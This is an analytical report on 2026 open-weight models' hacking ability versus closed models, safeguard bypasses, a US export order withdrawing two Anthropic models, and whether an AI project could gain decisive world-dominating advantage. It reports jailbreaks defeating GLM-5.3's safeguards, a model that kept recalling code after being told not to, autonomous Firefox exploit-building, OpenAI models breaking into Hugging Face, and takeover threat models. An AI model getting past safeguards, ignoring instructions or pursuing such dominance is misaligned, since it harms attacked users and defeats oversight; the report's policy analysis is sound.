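Two tests compared GLM-5.2 with older models. The first was a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest need only some technical background, and the hardest usually need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which the model had to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly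 seven months older.

The difference between four months and seven is one release in Anthropic's Opus series. On the network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled, so AISI matched it with Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. It also gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks and the networks have no defenders responding to attacks. Still, the leaders seem to be furthest ahead in long attacks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts.

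CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in hacking, which gives a lag of about four months. Overall, it found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Epoch AI instead found a longer lag in hacking than overall. Its average overall lag was four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.

Part of the explanation is that they measured different models. Epoch AI's overall average covers January to May 2026, before GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 existed. The choice of tests also matters. On a public test based on school mathematics competitions, CAISI found almost no gap, with GLM-5.2 scoring 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Private questions again widened the gap, and the mathematics test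 was too easy to show one. An overall lag therefore depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. It also varies by skill. In September, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3* (in Spanish). If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. Chance could easily produce a gap of 1.5 points in that many attempts, so the test doesn't show that either model is better at building exploits. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a reason to present open models as dangerous, but little commercial reason to present a free rival as nearly equal to its own restricted model.

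This result is hard to reconcile with Barry's estimate. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Mythos Preview did not yet exist six to seven months earlier, in January or February. GLM-5.3 had therefore reached the level of the models before Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, but had almost reached the level of Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test.

Both can be right if GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at carrying out whole attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Its average success rate was therefore at most 3/13, or 23%. Mythos Preview averaged 29.2% on Irregular's benchmark, so GLM-5.3 was still behind if the scenarios were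 the same.

| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best available, January to May | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
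| Fasano and colleagues, September | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | Under 5 months, if it equals Mythos Preview |

CAISI published a second assessment, of GLM-5.3, on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that this was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Some tests probably overstate how well all models find unknown software flaws. Researchers at Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had recalled the original code from memory, which can make a planted change stand out. It continued to do this after they told it not to. Closed models recall code too, so this needn't distort comparisons between models, but it inflates all their results. GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, is also weak evidence of skill at finding unknown flaws,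 since that test uses flaws already on record and Epoch AI considers it essentially too easy for the best models.

The average lags were a poor guide to when a model like Mythos Preview would become freely available. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, ordinary closed models would have caught up in November, and open models four to seven months behind those would have arrived between March and June 2027. One arrived in August 2026, judging by Anthropic's test. AISI had warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps. The seven-month estimate is uncertain, but a defender who planned on the average would have expected at least six more months than it got.

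Open models are also cheaper to use. A full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who wants to try the same simple method on thousands of targets may therefore prefer the older and weaker V4-Pro.

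### Safeguards on an open model

These comparisons measure what a model can do, and an attacker may not be able to get it to do all of that. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a paying customer would have had to get past those safeguards.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 with a system that screened requests, another that monitored the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights. Someone who runs the model on private computers can leave out the two systems and, as AISI notes, can often easily reverse the training.

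In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular's researchers met no refusals in 13 scenarios. GLM-5.2 had been little better, as CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. These figures understate the problem because the testers did not retrain the models.

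For a criminal, the important date is when a capable model first becomes available without working safeguards. GLM-5.3 may have been the most useful hacking model that many attackers could get, even if it trailed the best closed models by half a year in ability.

### What the delay was worth

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights about twenty weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, rather than publish its weights in April, kept that level of exploit building away from the public for those twenty weeks. The decision gained less when compared with selling the model through a service with safeguards, because attackers would have had to defeat the safeguards and defenders outside Project Glasswing could have used the model too.

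Anthropic may also have slowed its competitors a little by not putting Mythos Preview on sale, because this left them few of its answers to distil. Nobody outside Z.ai can say whether GLM-5.3 would have come sooner if Mythos Preview had been on sale.

How much good twenty weeks did depends on how quickly people repair software. Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders remove half of the flaws a model could exploit every three months. The share that remains after t months is

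2^(−t/3).

About a third of the flaws would remain after twenty weeks, and 90% would remain after the two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3. The calculation favors Anthropic because it leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding and the many users who are slow to install repairs. Large companies in Project Glasswing may have repaired most of the flaws they found, but attackers can choose a target that has repaired none, such as a hospital with old equipment.

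Repairs can even help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. During that interval, called the patch gap, anyone can study a repair to learn what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do so without human help. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out.

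It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox, once in only 12 hours. In each case it produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Once everything was set up, the computing cost about $1,000 a version. The researchers spent just over $100,000 in total, or roughly $17,000 a version, including earlier trials and building a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would face some of the same costs, which a criminal group could afford more easily than a teenager could. An attacker who obtained a finished set-up would pay only the $1,000 a version.

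Mozilla had worked on Firefox with Anthropic's Mythos Preview for months, but this had not removed a second, unpublished flaw that the attacks on the most recent versions needed. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome and failed, though they warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They mention Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November.

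Ament and colleagues conclude that developers should keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and should release them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days. Changes like these would do more lasting good than finding any one flaw, because they also help against the next model.

### Would an open Mythos have been harmless?

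Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks people have exaggerated the danger. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert sees this as weakening the case for banning open models. Lambert has also claimed that releasing Mythos openly in April would have been "fine", though he has partly retreated from that.

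The lack of known attacks is some evidence for his view. If GLM-5.3 had suddenly turned large numbers of amateurs into capable hackers, people should have noticed a rise in break-ins, even without knowing which model was responsible. The lack of attacks also fits the curl result and AISLE's report, which suggest that attackers could already find many flaws with older tools. Skilled groups could break into computers long before either model existed, and may not have urgently needed a new way to do it.

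But a month is a short time, and such attacks are hard to trace. Investigators normally can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it, and Z.ai has no record of what people do with a downloaded copy. Victims often discover a careful intrusion long after it happened. Lambert's observation also predates the Firefox study, which showed that the model could attack current software that around 200 million people use. The study was a demonstration, and the researchers made no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

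A rough calculation shows how little a quiet month should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that GLM-5.3 is a serious danger or a minor one. If it is a serious danger, there is a 20% chance that somebody publicly traces a major attack to it within the first month. If it is a minor one, the chance is 2%. After a month with no such report, the probability that the model is a serious danger falls from 50% to

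(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 45%.

The percentages are invented. Someone who thinks investigators would trace such attacks quickly should lower the probability more. A quiet year would also be much stronger evidence than a quiet month.

Lambert's claim about April is harder still to test, because the defenders had a head start before GLM-5.3 arrived. If few serious attacks followed in the autumn, the danger may have been small all along, or the defenders may have repaired the worst flaws in time. Those who favour restriction also can't show that the 10,000 flaws would have led to attacks, since criminals might never have found most of them or might have had no use for them. Epoch AI expected that wide access to abilities like those of Mythos Preview would force people to repair software much faster or suffer more successful attacks. That prediction is more cautious than a forecast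 of catastrophe, and it allows for a good deal of damage in an outcome that some people would still call fine.

Settling the question would require knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights on 7 April. The closest available substitute is to compare how often intruders broke into Project Glasswing participants after August with how often they broke into similar organisations that did not take part. That comparison would be biased, because Anthropic chose participants for the importance of their software, and such organisations attract better attackers and employ better defenders. It would also miss some of the benefit, since companies that never used Mythos Preview still gain when they install software that a participant has repaired.

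## The US order that withdrew two Anthropic models in June 2026

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, but in June 2026 a US export-control order led it to withdraw two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users worldwide three days after their release. Anthropic lost control over who could use the models, even though it kept the weights throughout and no one else obtained them. The order could not restrict models made in China, one of which was released within days.

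### From a voluntary framework to an order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks and another White House official pushed for a clause against compulsory licensing. The final text says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

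A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government acted after learning of their report.

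The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing the two models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that recalling models for such a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same exploit demonstration. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's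 account, which is that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic had an interest in the results of its tests, but if they are right, the withdrawal did little to keep that particular ability from attackers.

In a second letter on 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, nearly three weeks after it was withdrawn. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to help test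 them, and computing power for research.

OpenAI received no such letter, but at the government's request it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July.

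### How an export control reached a chatbot's users

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

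Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States also counts as an export under the law, called a "deemed export", so an export rule could apply to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic in California. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order barred most engineers at the leading laboratories from using their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

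The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the risk that the models would support military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives the second ground some factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using that ground to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

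Answering a question also probably isn't an export. Giving a foreigner the model's weights probably would be, but someone who uses Fable 5 never sees them. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

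The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. They do so even though an expert can sometimes work back from object code to the source code that programmers wrote, slowly and with difficulty. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation hardly makes a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

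An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The weakness of the legal case for the controls made little practical difference in June, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a court would have taken much longer to decide.

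### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) applies that description to a framework the administration has never published. He makes the full case in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that no single step created a licence, but that the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access.

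GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for this. No order applied to it, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 launched. However, Just Security points out that the June executive order cites no law that would permit compulsory licensing, and predicts that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose it. A developer can therefore legally decline to take part in the framework, but doing so would carry considerable risk, since the Commerce Department could send it an export letter on the day it launched a model.

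In some ways the arrangement gives companies less protection than a licence would. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard it has to meet and appeal against a refusal. Officials described the finished framework to AI companies in August, but Fortune (2026) reports that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the two terms that determine which models it covers. Conner adds that outsiders don't know who has access to the framework or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

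Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order continued that dispute. Conner warns that a president could secretly give his own party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other party's committee.

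But Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. They disagree with the administration mainly about who decides, on what evidence, and whether a company can challenge the decision. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

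### What the order could not reach

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and anyone could download its weights by 16 June. They describe the launch as a response to Washington. The order may have influenced the launch's timing and its advertising, which promised access without borders. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June, so the order was not why Z.ai built it.

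GLM-5.2 was much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it also had weaker safeguards than Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. During those weeks in June, the public could download GLM-5.2, which had few safeguards, but could not use a more powerful model with strong ones.

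The voluntary framework left the same gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open models once they are released. The framework relies on developers wanting Washington's goodwill, so it could hardly bind Chinese companies anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion is harder to justify for American developers. If the reported definition is right, a company could avoid review altogether by publishing its weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models.

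Critics of the June order say it also sent customers to Chinese developers. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that users go elsewhere whenever Washington makes American models less reliable. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026.

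These figures are weak evidence of the order's effect. Much of that growth probably came before June, Chinese models are much cheaper, and OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models. The order more plausibly affected foreign governments and large companies. They plan years ahead and now know that they can lose access to an American model in one evening, a risk they would not face with an open-weight model.

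### The campaign to ban open-weight models

In July officials threatened Chinese developers directly. Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of covert distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites a source close to the administration who said leading American laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

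Uren opposes a ban because American companies have good reasons to use these models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. Their safeguards interfered because the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the models' providers couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept its sensitive data in-house, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

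A ban would serve some of its supporters' aims much better than others. It could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese software and take some customers away from distillers. It would do almost nothing to stop a criminal who already has a copy, just as export controls did not keep PGP from anyone determined to have it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

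A ban would also be hard to defend in court. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Judge Patel ruled in 1996 that encryption code was speech, and courts may also have to decide whether publishing weights is speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers this unclear and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

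By November the proposals had become narrower. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, with Airbnb and DoorDash among its examples. According to The Record, they recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. If adopted, these measures would still leave most private companies free to use Chinese models.

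Security concerns about open-weight models may extend to closed ones. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects officials who worry that users will strip an open model's safeguards to ask next whether customers will distil or jailbreak a closed model, and whether thieves will steal it from a poorly guarded data centre. The June order supports this prediction, since it began with a jailbreak of a closed model that Anthropic sold as a service.

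### Pressure on developers in China

Beijing has more power over the leading open-weight developers than Washington does, and it already regulates them. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with China's internet regulator before offering an AI service to the public there. They had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says these rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. A model could therefore meet the rules and still be good at hacking.

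China may start restricting the release of its companies' advanced models. In July Chinese officials and AI companies discussed export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to a Reuters report summarised by RANE. Uren doubts that a government so concerned with order will tolerate the release of increasingly dangerous models for long. But China has a commercial reason to let releases continue, because free models win foreign users who might not otherwise trust a Chinese company.

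The releases have continued so far. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights more than seven weeks after the report of those talks, despite its own warning about the model's hacking skill. Its two-week delay shows that a Chinese developer can see a reason for caution, but there is no public evidence that Beijing asked for the delay. If Beijing required licences, it could stop the next release from Z.ai or Moonshot as abruptly as Washington stopped Fable 5, but it could not recall GLM-5.3's published weights.

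## Whether a project that automates AI research could pull away

The leading AI developers have usually been only months ahead of their followers. They might get much further ahead if AI systems took over AI research. A leader's models would help build stronger models, which would then do better research, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Followers with weaker models would improve more slowly and might never catch up.

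### What counts as a decisive lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A project can have this ability without using it. The advantage also depends on what rivals have, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, so technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

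It is hard to say whether anyone has ever had such an advantage. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant thought the United States might have had one just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

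A leader today would also have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would give a decisive military advantage only if it could stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give such an advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

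### Yudkowsky's two-year deadline

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) claims that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to do so. His reasons are that AI chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He does not derive the numbers, and elsewhere in the essay he gives the gap as six months, a year or three years.

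He infers that people have a limited time to learn how to make very powerful AI safe. Even if every powerful actor held back, weaker actors with less and less computing power would eventually be able to build it. He therefore thinks restraint only postpones the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide.

He also concludes that a careful project can't solve the problem by building a weak, harmless system, because a less careful project will soon build a stronger one. His usual example of the less careful project was Facebook's AI laboratory. The careful project would have to use its lead for what he calls a "pivotal act", which stops everyone else from building a system that destroys the world. His example is an AI that destroys all the world's AI chips, though he says he doesn't advocate that. He sees no safe shortcut, because any AI strong enough for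 such an act would itself be dangerous.

Yudkowsky's claim is about a fixed level of ability, while a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the leader is ahead of everyone else. Five followers could become able to destroy the world while the leader moved far beyond that level. His argument even requires the leader to have something close to a decisive advantage for a while, since otherwise the leader could not stop the others.

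His numbers are plausible for companies with a lot of money. Several of them matched GPT-3 within two years, and GLM-5.3 took less than five months to nearly match Mythos Preview at building exploits. If training costs fall by a factor of 3 a year, a model that cost $9 billion to train would cost $1 billion two years later. But he is too quick to dismiss delay. Even without a complete halt, a slower fall in costs would make a small group wait years longer to afford the same model, and safety researchers could use those years. We also can't tell from past cases what happens when the leader's own models do the research.

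### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a leader could pull away even without a sudden breakthrough. He started from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

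Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate the world.

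In his model, each project discovers ideas and chooses whether to share or hoard them. A project can use every shared idea as well as its own hoard, and it makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If S is the number of shared ideas, H is the number in a project's hoard and k is a constant, the project discovers new ideas at a rate of

k(S + H).

Every project can use the same shared ideas, S, so the project with the most private ideas makes the fastest progress and adds to its private ideas fastest. Because it benefits from the rest of the world's shared ideas while keeping its own, in the model it can pull away without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. This answers the common objection that it would have to.

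Leaks, spies and sales would all reduce the number of discoveries that only the leader has. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than spying, because spies and the organisations they infiltrate would still be human. He also thought a leader could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government, as DeepMind did while losing large sums. He predicted that the leading companies would "go quiet" and stop sharing their discoveries.

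### A larger lead in ideas can be a shorter lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument. He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. If the leader is G ideas ahead and a follower gains v ideas a year, the follower will reach the leader's present level after

T = G/v

years. A lead of 90 ideas is therefore three years if the follower gains 30 ideas a year, but only about four months if it gains 300.

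Suppose first that no project shares anything and that each project's stock of ideas doubles every year. A leader with 200 ideas is 100 ideas, or one year, ahead of a follower with 100. A year later they have 400 and 200, so the lead has doubled to 200 ideas, but the follower still needs one year to cover it. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but the second stays three seconds behind the first.

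Now suppose that projects share most ideas. Kokotajlo compares the shared ideas to a strong wind that pushes both cars. The leader is 90 ideas ahead, and research speeds up until the world shares 270 new ideas a year. The leader discovers another 30 that it keeps to itself, and the follower discovers 20. After a year the leader is 100 ideas ahead. But the follower now gains 290 ideas a year, so it could cover the distance in about four months, instead of the three years it would have needed at the old speed of 30 ideas a year.

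Kokotajlo's original argument assumed that as progress speeds up, the lead a project needs for domination shrinks along with the lead it has. Four months at ten times the old speed would then be worth about as much as three years used to be. If everyone speeds up together, the leader's advantage over its rivals stays about the same, and a three-year lead was not enough to conquer the world at the old speed. To gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead, the project would have to stay three years ahead while everyone else worked ten times as fast. Kokotajlo concluded that this was almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

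Grace argued in 2014 that until a project produces most of its own improvements, it gets most of them from the rest of the world, which must then be improving about as fast as the project.

### If one project did 30% of the research

Kokotajlo kept one exception. He thought that if a single company did about 30% of the important research at the start of a period of rapid progress lasting several years, it would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Simple arithmetic makes it possible to test this. Suppose the leader produces a share s of all progress and hoards it, while its followers share everything else. If they start level, then after t years a follower needs another

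st/(1 − s)

years to reach the leader's present level. The table gives the results after two years. The last two columns convert the lead into years of progress at the old speed, for comparison with the 30-year lead in Kokotajlo's historical argument.

| Leader's share of all progress | Time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level | Lead in years of old-speed progress, if research is 10 times as fast | The same, if research is 100 times as fast |
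|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 months | 2 | 20 |
| 30% | 10 months | 6 | 60 |
| 50% | 24 months | 10 | 100 |

If research is ten times as fast, in two years a company with a 30% share gains what would have taken six years at the old speed, well short of the 30 years it needs. If research is a hundred times as fast, it gains 60 years' worth, twice what it needs. The exception therefore depends as much on the speed of research as on the company's share. That share could rise if the ideas the leader keeps secret made it steadily more productive. The lead would shrink if followers rediscovered those ideas, as American academics rediscovered GCHQ's.

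Christiano doubted that a company could keep such a large share. Companies let others use their technology for money, which they spend on developing more. A company that refused to sell would have less money than its competitors and would buy less computing power. If computing power were decisive, a project with more of it than all the others combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending. He wrote that it would then be a "coalition of states" rather than a project.

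He agreed that a major power could pull ahead of other countries and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less and less time as progress accelerated. A state wouldn't have a company's funding problem because, as Kokotajlo pointed out in reply, it could tax an economy that was growing quickly thanks to shared AI technology and spend the revenue on its own secret project.

A company can partly avoid the problem by selling a model's answers while keeping its methods secret, as closed developers already do. But a company that became very powerful this way would still be subject to a government. Christiano thought in 2014 that a state was more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to take over the world's resources. The American order of June 2026, which made Anthropic switch off two models within hours, is a mild example of a government's power over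 a company.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating parts of the work, but people were still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

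Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work and still only keep progress steady if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The interview also came several weeks after the report, and "a major factor" is vague enough to cover a tool that helps engineers fix errors. The October finding is better evidence because it comes from a formal assessment of this question.

Anthropic seems to have gained more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's research in October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

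Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is the kind of hoarding Kokotajlo described, and it suggests Anthropic thinks its rivals lack some of its methods.

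Doubling the speed of research could lengthen a lead or shorten it, depending on whether rivals speed up too. Suppose a follower is four months behind. If only the leader's research becomes twice as fast, in a year the leader will make 24 months of progress at the old speed and the follower 12, so the follower will then need 16 months to reach the leader's new level. If both speed up equally, the follower will need only two months to cover the original four-month gap. As long as companies sell their best research tools, much of the benefit reaches their rivals, as it did when MiniMax used Claude Code.

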